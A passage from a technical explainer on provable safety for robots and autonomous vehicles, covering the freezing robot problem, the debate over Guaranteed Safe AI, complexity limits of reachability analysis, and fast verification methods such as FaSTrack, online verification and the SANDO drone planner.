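If the predicted sets are large enough, the robot has nowhere safe to go, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Suppose someone is standing 5 metres ahead in a corridor 2 metres wide. If we assume only that the person moves no faster than 2 m/s, after three seconds they could be anywhere in the corridor up to 1 metre behind the robot's present position. The robot can back away, but if its top speed is 1.5 m/s, the person could eventually catch up, so neither moving nor standing still is safe. Passive safety solves this in theory by counting only collisions that occur while the robot is moving, so the robot may stop and wait.

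Liu and co-authors measured in simulation how much this waiting can delay a robot. Their robot had a top speed of 1.5 m/s and had to cross about 23 metres of a 24 by 30 metre hall with 60 pedestrians. If top speed is the only limit on people's movement, the areas that 60 people could reach within one second add up to more than the hall's floor area. The robot used one of three safety systems. One used only people's top speed, one also used the acceleration limit, and one slowed or stopped the robot when anyone entered fixed zones around it, following the ISO 13482 standard for personal care robots.

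| Safety system | Average speed with the crowd | Average speed against the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed only | 0.25 m/s | 0.05 m/s |
| Fixed zones | 0.27 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| Top speed and acceleration | 0.92 m/s | 0.15 m/s |

The robot never hit anyone while moving, and it always reached its goal. But travelling against the crowd took almost nine minutes with the top-speed limit alone and more than two and a half minutes with the acceleration limit, even though the simulated pedestrians tried to keep out of its way. The planner may also have contributed to the delay, because it treated people as stationary obstacles and rarely steered the robot around them.

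One way to free the robot is to assume that people will make room for it. They often do, but the proof then depends on their cooperation. Another way is to limit the failure set to harmful contact. Liu and Althoff did this for a robot arm that works beside a person, using limits on impact force from an industrial standard. They chose the disturbance set for their collision model from real collisions between the arm and a human hand. The robot slowed down whenever the predicted force could exceed the limit. This approach suits a slow arm or a light robot better than a heavy vehicle, because almost any contact with a heavy vehicle at walking speed is harmful.

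### Can a proof about a model guarantee anything physical?

Some AI researchers want to extend such proofs beyond robots. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that advanced AI systems come with quantitative safety guarantees. These would rest on a mathematical model of the world, a precise statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the AI's outputs against both.

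Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. He says that despite enormous investment, no manufacturer sells a self-driving car with a guarantee that it will not crash, and that formal methods verify only the simplified models inside the car. He expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. He adds that a proof about a machine is of little use unless someone can confirm that the real machine matches the one in the proof, which would take continual inspection.

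*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the position paper's authors, accepts that the guarantees concern a model but argues that the model does not have to be exact. For example, a model that only sets an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature can be correct without predicting the temperature. Measurements of the starting conditions also need only be good enough to give a bound. If reality departs from the model, a monitor can detect it and hand over to a more cautious controller. Agustin Martinez Suñe adds that the proposal does not depend on a failure rate of zero, because the safety requirement can itself be a limit on the probability of harm.

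Robots support the reply on exactness. Dickson's demand for faithful models is too strong, at least where a simple bound covers all the details. For example, the proof for a wet floor needs only a lower limit on how hard the robot can brake, not a theory of how water affects rubber. Likewise, a robot can avoid pedestrians without knowing what they intend to do.

But he is right that such a bound is a claim about the world that no proof can establish. About one pedestrian test in eighty broke Liu's limits, and no number of recorded braking runs can rule out a worse one. The statistical version that Martinez Suñe describes is more realistic, but it needs a lot of data when failures have to be very rare. Liu cites researchers who argue that robots working near people need a failure probability below one in 100 million. For a model with five adjustable lengths, the coverage formula would require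 about 500 million recorded runs to show that departures from the model are that rare. Collisions should be much rarer than departures, but showing this takes further assumptions.

A conditional guarantee needs a monitor to check that its conditions hold. In the simulated car tests by Bohrer and colleagues, only the monitor revealed how often the car's motion departed from the model. A commenter on the reply, who had attended the workshop where the position paper was drafted, makes two further objections. The first, that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real, misunderstands what the monitor is for.

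The commenter's other objection, that useful over-approximations are not feasible for the systems that matter most, is harder to answer. Another commenter asks how anyone would construct one for human psychology. Pedestrians' motion can be bounded because they have to cover a distance to collide with the robot, and they have a top speed. Nobody has proposed a comparable limit on how far an AI system could change a person's mind in three seconds. Even for pedestrians, the safest limit slowed a robot in a crowd to 5 centimetres per second.

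## Why does the cost grow so quickly with the robot and its surroundings?

The computation needed for a safety proof varies enormously. Set propagation can handle a heat model with 125,000 state variables, while Derajić puts the usual limit for grid-based Hamilton-Jacobi analysis at five or six, fewer than a drone has. Some of this computation is inherent in the problem, so no future algorithm can avoid it. The rest comes from how present methods store and search the possible states.

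### Questions that no algorithm can always answer

Reachability is decidable for a class of systems if a single algorithm stops with a correct yes or no for every system in the class. Small details of the model can determine whether such an algorithm exists. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) locates the boundary between decidable and undecidable cases for rectangular automata, which are hybrid systems whose variables change at rates between fixed limits. One of its examples is a water tank whose level falls by 2 to 4 centimetres per second when a valve is in one position and rises by 1 to 3 when the valve is in the other.

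Reachability is decidable for these systems under two restrictions. The system must never compare two variables that have different rate limits, and whenever a variable's rate limits change, the variable must restart from a value in a fixed range. The water tank breaks the second restriction because its level doesn't jump when someone turns the valve. Most robots break it too, since a robot's speed doesn't jump when it starts to brake.

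A single variable that breaks this restriction is enough to make reachability undecidable. Henzinger's group proved this for systems that contain only ordinary clocks and one stopwatch, a clock that can pause and keep its reading. A robot model with several timers and a counter for total driving time belongs to this class. Such a system can simulate a two-counter machine, a minimal computer that stores two whole numbers and can carry out any computation. A real-valued variable can hold a whole number *n* of any size, for instance as 1/2ⁿ. An algorithm that decided reachability could therefore determine whether any given program halts, which Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do.

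For a rectangular automaton, a program can compute exactly which states the system can reach after one change of mode, after two, and so on. If a collision is possible, the program eventually finds it. If no collision is possible, new states may keep appearing, and the program may run forever. A sound program that always stops must therefore fail to prove some safe systems safe. Individual rectangular automata can still be easy to verify, as the braking robot was.

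### Questions that take too long in the worst case

Motion planning is the problem of deciding whether a robot can get from a start to a goal without a collision. Algorithms can always solve it when the obstacles are stationary, but in 1979 John Reif proved that the general problem is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the problem's description. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, and computer scientists generally expect such problems to take exponential time in the worst case.

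Reif's result concerns robots made of any number of polyhedral parts connected by ball joints. LaValle's textbook section *Lower bounds for motion planning* describes the proof, in which a robot with many dangling parts simulates a computer by moving through a system of tunnels. John Canny later showed that the problem lies in PSPACE, so it is no harder than Reif's lower bound. However, Reif and Sharir note in *Motion Planning in the Presence of Moving Obstacles* that for a robot with a fixed number of joints, the time grows only as a power of the problem's size. This case includes a wheeled robot among stationary obstacles, if we ignore how quickly it can brake.

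When the obstacles move, the problem can be hard even with a fixed number of joints. Reif and Sharir considered a disc with limited speed that moves in three dimensions among rotating obstacles whose motions are all known in advance. This problem is PSPACE-hard too. Their proof stores the computer's memory in the binary digits of the disc's arrival time. The disc passes through gates with two exits, and rotating half-discs open one exit or the other depending on one of these digits. A chain of gates reads the digits, and other devices delay the disc to write new ones. Without a speed limit, the three-dimensional problem is still NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

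The difficulty of planning around moving obstacles depends on the details of the problem. Reif and Sharir found a polynomial-time algorithm for a robot that moves without rotating on a flat floor, among a fixed number of convex obstacles that each travel at a constant velocity. In three dimensions, with any number of such obstacles, their algorithm takes exponential time. *Motion planning among time dependent obstacles* (1988) models the problem more simply as a graph that changes over time, and proves that deciding whether the graph contains a path is PSPACE-complete, meaning both PSPACE-hard and in PSPACE.

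The game in Hamilton-Jacobi analysis is closer to a problem in which an opponent reacts to the robot. In *Continuous Alternation*, Reif and Tate (1993) studied a robot that has to reach a goal in three dimensions while one pursuer tries to stop it. Both have limited speeds, and the other obstacles are stationary. They proved that this problem requires exponential time in the worst case, even though only two objects move and each has three coordinates. Earlier hardness results for robots with complete information had relied on unproved assumptions.

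### Why a real robot may be easier

These theorems describe the hardest cases, which may be very different from an office or a warehouse. In Reif and Tate's proof, the robot is a cube whose position across a tunnel encodes the memory of a computer. For a memory of *n* cells, the cube's sides are 2¹⁻⁴ⁿ units long, while the tunnel can be 4 units wide. With only ten cells and units of metres, the cube is about two trillionths of a metre across, much smaller than an atom.

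The problem is easier if the robot has room to spare. If some winning strategy always keeps the robot at least a distance ε from the pursuer and all obstacles, Reif and Tate's algorithm finds a winning strategy in a time that grows only as a power of *n*/ε, where *n* is now the length of the obstacles' description. (For some kinds of speed limit, the robot has to exceed the limit slightly.) Real robots need a margin anyway, so worst-case hardness is a weak reason to give up on finding strategies for them, though it does rule out a method that is exact, fast and applicable to every case.

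A grid with *N* points per axis has *N*ⁿ nodes for *n* state variables. If *n* is fixed, a finer grid increases the computation only as a power of *N*, though this can still be too much to be practical. Each new variable multiplies the computation by *N*.

### The size of the grid

The table shows the memory needed for a fairly coarse grid with 51 points per axis and 4 bytes per value. The figures cover only one array of values, and a solver usually needs several.

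| State variables | Example | Grid nodes | Memory for one array |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Robot braking in front of a wall | 2,601 | 10 kilobytes |
| 3 | Air3D | 132,651 | 0.5 megabytes |
| 4 | Positions of two vehicles on a floor | 6.8 million | 27 megabytes |
| 6 | Positions and headings of two vehicles | 17.6 billion | 70 gigabytes |
| 10 | Drone | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 480 petabytes |

The drone model comes from Jang and Xiao (2026), *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*. It has three variables for position, three for velocity and four for how far and how fast the drone tilts.

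On a 10-metre axis, 51 points are 20 centimetres apart, which is too coarse for a robot that has to pass through a doorway with a few centimetres to spare. Reducing the spacing to 2 centimetres on only the two position axes of a four-variable problem raises the memory from 27 megabytes to 2.6 gigabytes. A finer grid also needs shorter time steps, so halving the spacing on all four axes multiplies the number of points by 16 and the computation by 32.

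Not every method has this problem. A zonotope with 50 generators in ten dimensions can be stored as only 510 numbers, but it describes a much simpler shape than a grid can, and the result applies to only one given controller.

### What a faster solver can do

Weekly and Bayen tested how far they could raise the limit with better software and hardware. Their solver runs on a graphics processor and uses the standard numerical scheme. It combines several stages of the calculation so that intermediate results stay on the processor, and it cuts the divisions in one often-repeated formula from 13 to 1. Small grids also fit into the processor's fast cache. The table compares their solver with an established one on the same workstation.

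| Problem | Points per axis | Established solver | New solver | Solutions per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air3D, 3 variables | 51 | 52 ms | 8.9 ms | 112 |
| Air3D, 3 variables | 101 | 804 ms | 102 ms | 9.8 |
| Pursuit, 4 variables | 31 | 150 ms | 16.4 ms | 61 |
| Pursuit, 4 variables | 51 | 3,885 ms | 222 ms | 4.5 |

On an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor, a small computer designed for robots, the solver still computed 35 solutions per second for Air3D with 51 points per axis, and 19 per second for the coarse four-variable problem. Engineers used to do such calculations in advance, often over minutes or hours.

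Part of the gain comes from storing numbers in 32 bits instead of 64, which made the solver 21 to 33 times faster. In the four-variable problems, the lower precision changed the classification of up to 0.1% of the cells, so Weekly and Bayen advise treating a thin band along the boundary of the tube as uncertain. They have not yet compared a safety filter that uses their solver with one that uses a precomputed tube, which they call the most direct test of their approach.

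They acknowledge the limit at four variables, writing that the growth is still exponential and "we only move the constants". For larger problems they recommend splitting the state into smaller groups of variables or using learned approximations. In their timings, going from 31 to 51 points per axis in four dimensions multiplied the number of cells by 7 and the time by 13.5. Adding a fifth variable with 51 points would make the computation take at least 51 times as long, or more than 11 seconds. A sixth would bring the total to nearly ten minutes, but the array wouldn't fit in the workstation card's 20 gigabytes of memory. If computers doubled in speed every two years, it would take more than eleven years to make up for each extra variable.

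### When someone moves the furniture

The calculation has to be fast because each solution applies to only one arrangement of obstacles. Jang and Xiao took 53 to 248 milliseconds to solve a new scene on a grid for a car that steers but drives at a fixed speed. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s covers 8 to 37 centimetres in that time, and it must rely on an outdated safe set until the calculation finishes. The delay would be far longer with five or six state variables.

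Solving every arrangement in advance is not realistic either. A floor of 10 by 10 squares, each free or occupied, has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible layouts. An engineer could instead treat the obstacles' positions and sizes as additional state variables, but each round obstacle would add three and make the grid 132,651 times larger.

When obstacles move along known paths, the clearance function changes with time. Derajić points out that the value function may then never settle into a steady solution for an unlimited horizon. The program has to store the values for each moment separately, and they are valid only as long as the prediction of the obstacles' paths holds.

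### Two walls that cannot both be avoided

If we compute a safe set for each obstacle separately and accept every state that lies in all of them, the total cost grows only in proportion to the number of obstacles. However, this method fails for a vehicle in a dead end, as it did for the drone between two pillars.

Suppose a vehicle drives at a fixed 1.5 m/s and can turn by at most 1 radian per second, so its tightest turn has a radius of 1.5 metres. It is 2 metres from a corner where two long walls meet at a right angle, and is heading straight into it. If only one of the walls existed, the vehicle could turn away from it and clear it by 97 centimetres. The state is therefore in the safe set for each wall alone. But with both walls present, turning away from one takes the vehicle into the other. To avoid both, it must turn through 135 degrees, which requires starting at least 3.62 metres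 from the corner.

In terms of value functions,

*V* ≤ min(*V*₁, *V*₂),

where *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the values for each wall alone and *V* is the value for both together. Jang and Xiao, who credit this result to earlier work by Solanki and co-authors, note that the error always lies on the unsafe side. Combining the sets can create false-safe states, but it never rejects a safe one.

They also tested their simulated car in dead ends made of arcs of almost touching discs, too tight for the car to turn around in. The car started from states that counted as safe under the combined safe sets, but it still collided in 1.3% of one-second runs. The values for individual discs were practically exact, so errors in them cannot explain the collisions. When the program solved each whole scene at once, at most 0.2% of runs ended in a collision in any type of scene, because of the remaining errors from the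 grid and the time steps.

### Free space in several pieces

Clutter causes a different problem for forward set propagation, because obstacles can split the set of positions the robot might reach. Suppose a drone's controller passes a pillar on the left if the drone is slightly to the left of the pillar's centre, and on the right otherwise. A set of starting positions that includes both cases ends up in two pieces, one on each side of the pillar. Any convex set that contains both pieces also contains part of the pillar, so the proof fails unless the program tracks the pieces separately. Collision checking is less of a problem, since checking a set against twenty obstacles takes only about twenty times as long as checking it against one.

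Each additional pillar can double the number of pieces, up to 1,024 after ten pillars, unless some can be merged. A grid does not need to track separate pieces, because it can represent a set with holes. The number of routes a planner has to choose from multiplies in the same way. Reif and Tate note that Canny and Reif used an exponential number of distinct routes around convex obstacles to prove that finding the shortest path in three dimensions is NP-hard.

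### Other agents

Each pedestrian adds little computation if the program includes no assumptions about how people respond to the robot. The program can then compute each person's possible positions separately, so the work grows in proportion to the number of people. Liu's predictions worked this way, but they made the robot very cautious, and it crept through the crowd.

To account for how agents respond to each other, the program has to include them all in the same state. Air3D needs only three variables for two vehicles because only their relative position and heading matter. A third vehicle raises the number to six and a fourth to nine, and a nine-variable grid with 51 points per axis would take 9 petabytes. With a single wall, even two vehicles need six variables, because it then matters where in the room they are. Analysing each pair separately would avoid this growth, but it fails as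 it did for the walls, because two pursuers can trap a vehicle that could escape from either one alone.

Planning motion for cooperating robots can be just as difficult. Demaine, Fekete and colleagues (2019) cite proofs from the 1980s that deciding whether a group of robots can reach a given arrangement is PSPACE-complete.

The amount of computation depends on how many agents there are and whether they interact. Weekly and Bayen simulated six drones fighting wildfires in changing wind, and computed which drone could reach each place first. A single calculation for the whole fleet took 15 to 17 milliseconds, compared with 69 to 77 for six separate ones, and the amount of computation would not grow with more drones. This works because all the drones obey the same equations and the calculation ignores collisions between them.

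### Paying for precision

If a proof fails because the computed set is too large, an engineer can increase the precision of the calculation. Shortening the time steps does this with fairly little extra computation. Halving them doubles the number of steps, and when the sets are zonotopes, the computation per step grows only as a power of the state dimension.

Splitting the set takes far more computation. To cut the error of the linear approximation to a hundredth, the program has to divide each variable's range into ten. Only variables that enter the equations nonlinearly need dividing. A car with uncertain speed, heading and steering angle has three such variables, which makes 1,000 sets. Six would make a million. The sets are independent, so processors can work on them in parallel, but with a million sets, each of a thousand processors would still have 1,000 to compute.

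The program may also have to split its sets repeatedly. If it must halve one range in every set each second to keep the sets small, it is following 1,024 sets after ten seconds. Whether this happens depends largely on the controller. A controller that steers the robot firmly back to its planned path keeps the possible motions close together, so the sets may never need splitting.

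## Which shortcuts make guarantees fast enough to use while driving or flying?

A robot that meets an unexpected obstacle may have a fraction of a second to find a safe motion, and a grid calculation with five or six state variables takes far longer. Engineers save time by splitting the calculation into smaller ones, doing most of it before the robot sets off, or checking only the motion the robot is about to make. These shortcuts do not need machine learning and can keep the guarantee, but they usually require extra assumptions or make the robot more cautious.

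### Splitting the dynamics

If a vehicle drives at a fixed speed *v* and can only steer, its position (*x*, *y*) changes at the rates *v* cos θ and *v* sin θ, where θ is its heading. Neither coordinate affects the other, so we can describe the vehicle by two smaller systems, one with the variables *x* and θ and the other with *y* and θ. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2016) shows when the solutions of such subsystems can be combined into a solution for the whole system.

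Suppose a square pillar occupies the values of *x* and *y* between −0.5 and 0.5. The vehicle can miss the pillar at a given instant exactly when it can keep *x* outside that range or can keep *y* outside it. Checking either coordinate involves only two variables. The states from which the vehicle cannot miss the pillar at that instant are therefore the overlap of two smaller sets, and combining them adds no error.

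With 251 grid points per axis, Chen and colleagues took about 80 minutes to compute this set directly and about 30 seconds to compute it in two parts. The direct method updates 15.8 million grid nodes, while the two smaller grids have 126,000 in total.

With two obstacles, the combined solution can be wrong, as it was for the vehicle heading into a corner, because the same steering has to avoid both. States where this happens are called leaking corners. *Threshold Strategy for Leaking Corner-Free Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability with Decomposed Computations* (He, Mariappan and colleagues, 2025) proves a condition that every leaking corner must satisfy, then uses it to find states that might be leaking corners and correct the value function locally. This keeps most of the reduction in computation.

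This kind of leaking corner does not arise when the subsystems share no controls. Chen and Tomlin (2015) showed in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* that fully separate systems can be solved in parts and recombined exactly. The ten-variable drone model, for example, splits into two four-variable systems for the horizontal directions and one two-variable system for height. With 51 points per axis, the three grids take up 54 megabytes, compared with 480 petabytes for a single ten-variable grid.

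These results concern a collision at one instant, but a robot has to avoid collisions at every instant. A fast drone might be unable to avoid crossing the pillar's range of *x* in the first second and its range of *y* in the third, yet never be inside the pillar. This state is in the overlap of the two subsystems' tubes, so we would wrongly reject it. The overlap is still safe to use because it includes every unsafe state, since a drone that cannot avoid the pillar cannot avoid either range.

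Chen and colleagues instead compute the sets for separate instants and take their union. The union is contained in the true tube but may not cover all of it, so this method can label unsafe states as safe. Suppose a vehicle can drive at any speed between 1 and 2 m/s toward a barrier that is 2 metres away and 10 centimetres thick. It will hit the barrier whatever speed it drives at, but the speed determines when. After 1.5 seconds, for instance, it may have covered anything from 1.5 to 3 metres. There is no single instant at which every possible speed would put the vehicle inside the barrier, so the union leaves out the vehicle's starting state, which becomes a false-safe state.

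A disturbance that acts on both subsystems, such as a gust of wind, makes the result for a single obstacle more conservative. The analysis uses the worst gust for each subsystem separately, although the real wind cannot blow in two directions at once.

Many robots do not split this neatly, because one part of the model depends on a variable in another. Bansal and colleagues describe an approximation that treats the missing variable as a disturbance. This would be useless for the braking robot, because its worst-case speed would never drop and no gap would be safe. *Guaranteed-Safe Approximate Reachability via State Dependency-Based Decomposition* (2019) also allows subsystems with missing variables, but computes the tubes of all the subsystems at the same time.

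### Planning with a simple model

Even a split calculation normally applies to only one arrangement of obstacles. FaSTrack (Fast and Safe Tracking) keeps obstacles out of the slow part of the calculation. *FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated the method on a simulated drone with the ten-variable model. An ordinary planner found a path through three-dimensional space by growing a tree of random branches, and the drone followed the path as closely as it could.

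The method needs a simple planning model and a realistic tracking model. Before the robot sets off, a program solves a game in which the planning model and the disturbance act to increase the distance between the two models, while the tracking model acts to reduce it. The program needs no map because the game depends only on the models' relative position and the robot's other variables, such as its speed. The solution gives a tracking error bound, which is the largest possible distance between the robot and the plan, and a controller that keeps the robot within that bound.

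While driving, the robot enlarges every obstacle it senses by this error bound, and the planner searches for a path around the enlarged obstacles. Any controller can steer while the error is small. The precomputed controller has to take over only when the error approaches the bound.

The bound can be worked out by hand for a simple robot that moves in any direction on a flat floor. Suppose the robot can accelerate at *b* along each axis even against the worst disturbance. The planning model is a point that moves at up to *P* along each axis and can reverse instantly. The axes share no controls, so analyzing one axis is enough.

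The robot is in most trouble when it is trailing the point at speed *P* and the point suddenly reverses. Their relative speed is then 2*P*, and the point gains (2*P*)²/(2*b*) = 2*P*²/*b* on the robot before the robot matches its speed again. If the robot was trailing by a distance *E* before the reversal, it trails by 2*P*²/*b* − *E* afterwards. The two distances are equal when

*E* = *P*²/*b*,

and no controller can guarantee less. Oddly, a robot that followed the point more closely would do worse, because a reversal could leave it almost twice as far behind.

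Suppose the robot is 50 centimetres wide, with *b* = 0.8 m/s² and *P* = 0.5 m/s, and approaches a corridor 1 metre wide. The bound is 31 centimetres. The planner enlarges each wall by 25 centimetres for half the robot's width and by another 31 for the tracking error, a total of more than 1.12 metres for the two walls. The planner therefore finds no way through, although the real robot would fit with 25 centimetres to spare on each side. If the planner lowers its speed to 0.4 m/s, the bound falls to 20 centimetres, which leaves a free strip 10 centimetres wide along the middle.

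A robot driving straight down the corridor would hardly leave the centreline. The bound is much larger because it covers every path the planner could choose, including one that zigzags at full speed. A planning model that turned less abruptly would give a smaller bound, but planning with it would take longer.

*FaSTrack* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to planning models that the robot cannot keep up with. The bound then grows over time at a known rate, so the planner has to leave more room around the later parts of its path. In one example, a car with five state variables follows a plan made for a car with three. The guarantee depends on the disturbance staying within its limits and the sensors detecting obstacles in time. It does not ensure that the planner always finds a path.

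### Precomputed manoeuvres

A robot can avoid much of this caution by planning with manoeuvres analysed in advance. Shreyas Kousik, Ram Vasudevan and colleagues developed this idea into reachability-based trajectory design. Before operation, a program computes everywhere the robot could be during each manoeuvre in a family described by a few adjustable parameters. This reachable set includes the tracking error for that manoeuvre. While driving, the robot works out which parameters each obstacle rules out and picks the best of the rest.

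Suppose the robot is 50 centimetres wide and can shift sideways by any distance *k*, up to 1 metre to the left (negative) or right (positive), before it passes a certain point. If it may miss the intended position by up to 10 centimetres, it could occupy anything from *k* − 0.35 to *k* + 0.35 metres. A post 20 centimetres wide in the middle therefore rules out every *k* between −0.45 and 0.45. An identical post 0.9 metres to the right rules out every *k* above 0.45. The robot has to shift left by at least 45 centimetres or do something else, such as stop.

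As with the clearance rule, the robot can safely handle the obstacles one at a time, because each value of *k* stands for one complete manoeuvre. But the robot can use only manoeuvres in the family, so it may find no safe one even when a more complicated motion would be safe. Each additional parameter also makes the advance computation larger.

*Bridging the Gap Between Safety and Real-Time Performance in Receding-Horizon Trajectory Design for Mobile Robots* (Kousik, Vaskov and colleagues, 2020) tested the method on a two-wheeled Segway robot and a small car-like rover. It reported no collisions in thousands of simulations and dozens of hardware runs in randomly arranged surroundings. These results support the method, but a few dozen hardware runs are far too few to show that failures are rare on real robots.

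The weak point is the tracking error. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier planner of this type that assumed a bound on the difference between its simple and detailed models, and they suggest that FaSTrack could supply the bound. REFINE (2022), a later method by Jinsun Liu, Vasudevan and colleagues, avoids the assumption by applying zonotopes directly to the detailed model of a car under its controller. They tested it on a one-tenth-scale race car.

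Precomputed results can also speed up an ordinary search. Besides their two tubes, Hu and colleagues compute the shortest time the robot would need to reach a goal if there were no obstacles. The planner uses this time to decide which states to explore first. The time does not depend on the map, so it remains usable when obstacles move.

### Always keeping a way out

An automated car meets too many different traffic situations to prepare for each one, but it only needs to check whether its next motion is safe. This takes a single forward calculation with the actual positions of the other vehicles, without computing the whole safe set. In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (2014), Althoff and Dolan proposed running this calculation during the drive and demonstrated it with an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University.

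The car plans in short pieces and always keeps a fallback manoeuvre ready:

1. While the car drives the current piece, the planner proposes the next one. A program adds a fallback that begins where this next piece ends and finishes at a standstill.
2. A verifier computes everywhere the car could be during the new piece and its fallback, and checks that this never overlaps with anywhere the other road users could be at the same time.
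3. If the check succeeds before the current piece ends, the car continues with the new piece.
4. If the check fails or takes too long, the car carries out the fallback that it already has.

The safety proof is by induction. The car starts at a standstill, which counts as safe. Suppose it is driving a verified piece with a verified fallback. If a new piece and fallback have passed the check by the time the current piece ends, the car drives the new piece and the same argument applies again. Otherwise, it carries out the old fallback, stops safely and waits until a new plan passes. The car is therefore always on a verified motion.

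If each piece lasts half a second, the robot approaching a wall at 1.5 m/s covers 0.75 metres per piece. The fallback needs another 1.125 metres, so a plan passes the check only if the wall is at least 1.875 metres away. The check succeeds at 2.7 metres and again half a second later at 1.95 metres. At 1.2 metres it fails, so the robot brakes without needing a preset braking point and stops 7.5 centimetres from the wall.

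The proof makes no assumption about the planner, so it holds even if the planner is badly programmed or does not account for traffic. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Using Online Verification to Prevent Autonomous Vehicles from Causing Accidents*, using critical situations recorded in real city traffic and a planner that ignored other road users. The verification layer let only safe trajectories through. "Safe" here means that the car does not cause an accident as long as others obey the traffic rules, so the result depends on the kind of prediction described earlier.

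The induction also requires that the car brakes as its model predicts, that the predictions behind the old fallback still hold when the car uses it, and that the place where it stops remains acceptable. Stopping is usually acceptable in a traffic jam but not on a level crossing. The method can also make the ride unpleasant, because if the computer is too slow or the planner happens to miss a safe way forward, the car brakes unnecessarily.

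Köhler and colleagues use a similar argument to show that their small car's planner always has a valid plan. Every plan ends with the car at rest, clear of all obstacles, so at the next step the rest of the old plan, followed by staying put, is still valid. The planner can then look for a better one. The car responded to a new target within 50 to 100 milliseconds, even while moving fast. The argument works because the obstacles never move and the model is assumed to be exact.

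### SANDO: safe corridors for a drone

The induction is harder to maintain when obstacles move in three dimensions. *SANDO* (Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues, 2026) presents a drone planner from MIT that computes its corridors and trajectory in flight, without precomputed reachable sets. The planner first searches for a rough path that keeps away from obstacles where possible. It then builds corridors of free space around that path and fits a smooth trajectory inside them.

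The drone's planner divides the planned trajectory into pieces of equal duration and enlarges each moving obstacle by the distance it could travel before the end of that piece. For example, if an obstacle can move at 1 m/s and each of five pieces lasts 0.4 seconds, the enlargement grows from 0.4 metres for the first piece to 2 metres for the last. Using 2 metres throughout would be simpler but would block space that no obstacle could reach in time. The planner also adds margins for measurement error and the drone's size, and allows for obstacles that might emerge from space the drone has not yet observed.

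Each piece of the trajectory is a cubic Bézier curve, which always stays within the convex shape spanned by its four control points. If those points lie in a convex region of free space, the whole piece does too, so no moment between time steps goes unchecked. An optimiser chooses a region for each piece and finds the smoothest trajectory. Kondo and colleagues solved many of the equations symbolically in advance, which made the optimisation up to 7.4 times faster. In simulations with moving obstacles, one optimisation took 3 to 4.3 milliseconds on average. On the drone's own computer, a complete planning cycle took about 18 to 36 milliseconds.

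Kondo and colleagues prove that the drone will not collide before the end of its current plan if the following conditions hold:

- No obstacle moves faster than its assumed top speed.
- The error in each obstacle's estimated position stays within a known bound.
- The drone never underestimates an obstacle's size.
- The drone follows its planned trajectory exactly.
- Any moving obstacle that the drone is not yet tracking is entirely inside space it has not yet seen.

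The margin for measurement error can also cover some tracking error or a slightly wrong size, as long as the total error stays within the margin.

They tested the planner in a simulated area of 100 by 40 metres, in which about two thirds of the obstacles moved. The table shows in how many of ten runs the drone reached the goal without a collision. In the first two columns of results, the drone received every obstacle's exact current position, but in the last it had to detect them with a simulated depth camera.

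| Obstacles | Enlargement grows with time | Full enlargement throughout | Growing enlargement, camera only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| 200 | 10 | 3 | 4 |

The growing enlargement clearly matters in the densest scene. With the camera, most failures happened because the drone noticed too late that an obstacle was moving. The obstacle was already on the map, so it was no longer in unseen space, but the tracker had not yet recognised it as moving. This breaks the theorem's last condition, so the collisions do not contradict the theorem, but they show how much it depends on the perception system.

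Planning further ahead did not help. With 200 obstacles and only the camera, plans 2 or 3 metres long succeeded in four of ten runs, and plans 5 or 6 metres long succeeded in one. With longer plans, the predicted areas that obstacles might occupy have more time to grow, and the plans take longer to compute.

Like the car, the drone continues with its old plan if it finds no new one. That plan ends in a hover, which the theorem covers only until the plan's time runs out, and an obstacle may arrive later. A car can often treat a standstill as safe because others are responsible for not hitting it. A drone could instead guarantee its safety by flying away, but only if it were faster than every obstacle and had open space around it. Kondo and colleagues therefore do not claim that the drone will always have a safe next plan.

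The real drone completed 18 flights without a collision. Six were among stationary obstacles, with speed limits of up to 6 m/s. The other twelve included moving obstacles, mostly foam shapes on wheeled platforms travelling at 0.5 m/s, and in one flight a person walking at random. The drone did all sensing and computing on board.

Kondo and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee did not strictly hold in these flights. They had allowed 30 centimetres for errors, but where they could measure it, the average error in the obstacle's position alone was 29 to 43 centimetres. The drone also strayed from its planned trajectory, typically by 21 to 57 centimetres. In one flight, the tracker recognised an obstacle only 1.2 seconds before the closest approach, and 78% of the attempts to replan in the next 2.5 seconds failed. The drone's own estimates implied that it would touch the obstacle, but they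 were wrong and it flew past.

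## Can a neural network controller be verified directly?

The earlier proofs cover controllers and planners that people wrote, and they rely on how those programs work. A neural network that steers a robot has no such readable structure, only a long list of numbers adjusted in training. But it is still an exact mathematical function, so a program can try to compute every command the network could give over a range of states, and then everywhere those commands could take the robot.

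### Many linear pieces

A typical controller network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum *z* through an activation function. The most common is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs *z* if *z* is positive and zero otherwise.

A ReLU neuron is either on or off. As long as no neuron switches, the whole network is a linear function of its inputs, so the network divides its input space into pieces, each with one linear formula. With *n* neurons there are 2ⁿ on-off patterns, which is more than 10¹⁵ for 50 neurons. Most of these patterns may never occur. For example, a single layer of 500 neurons with four inputs has at most 2.6 billion pieces, because 500 flat boundaries cannot cut a four-dimensional space into more, but that is still far too many to check one at a time.

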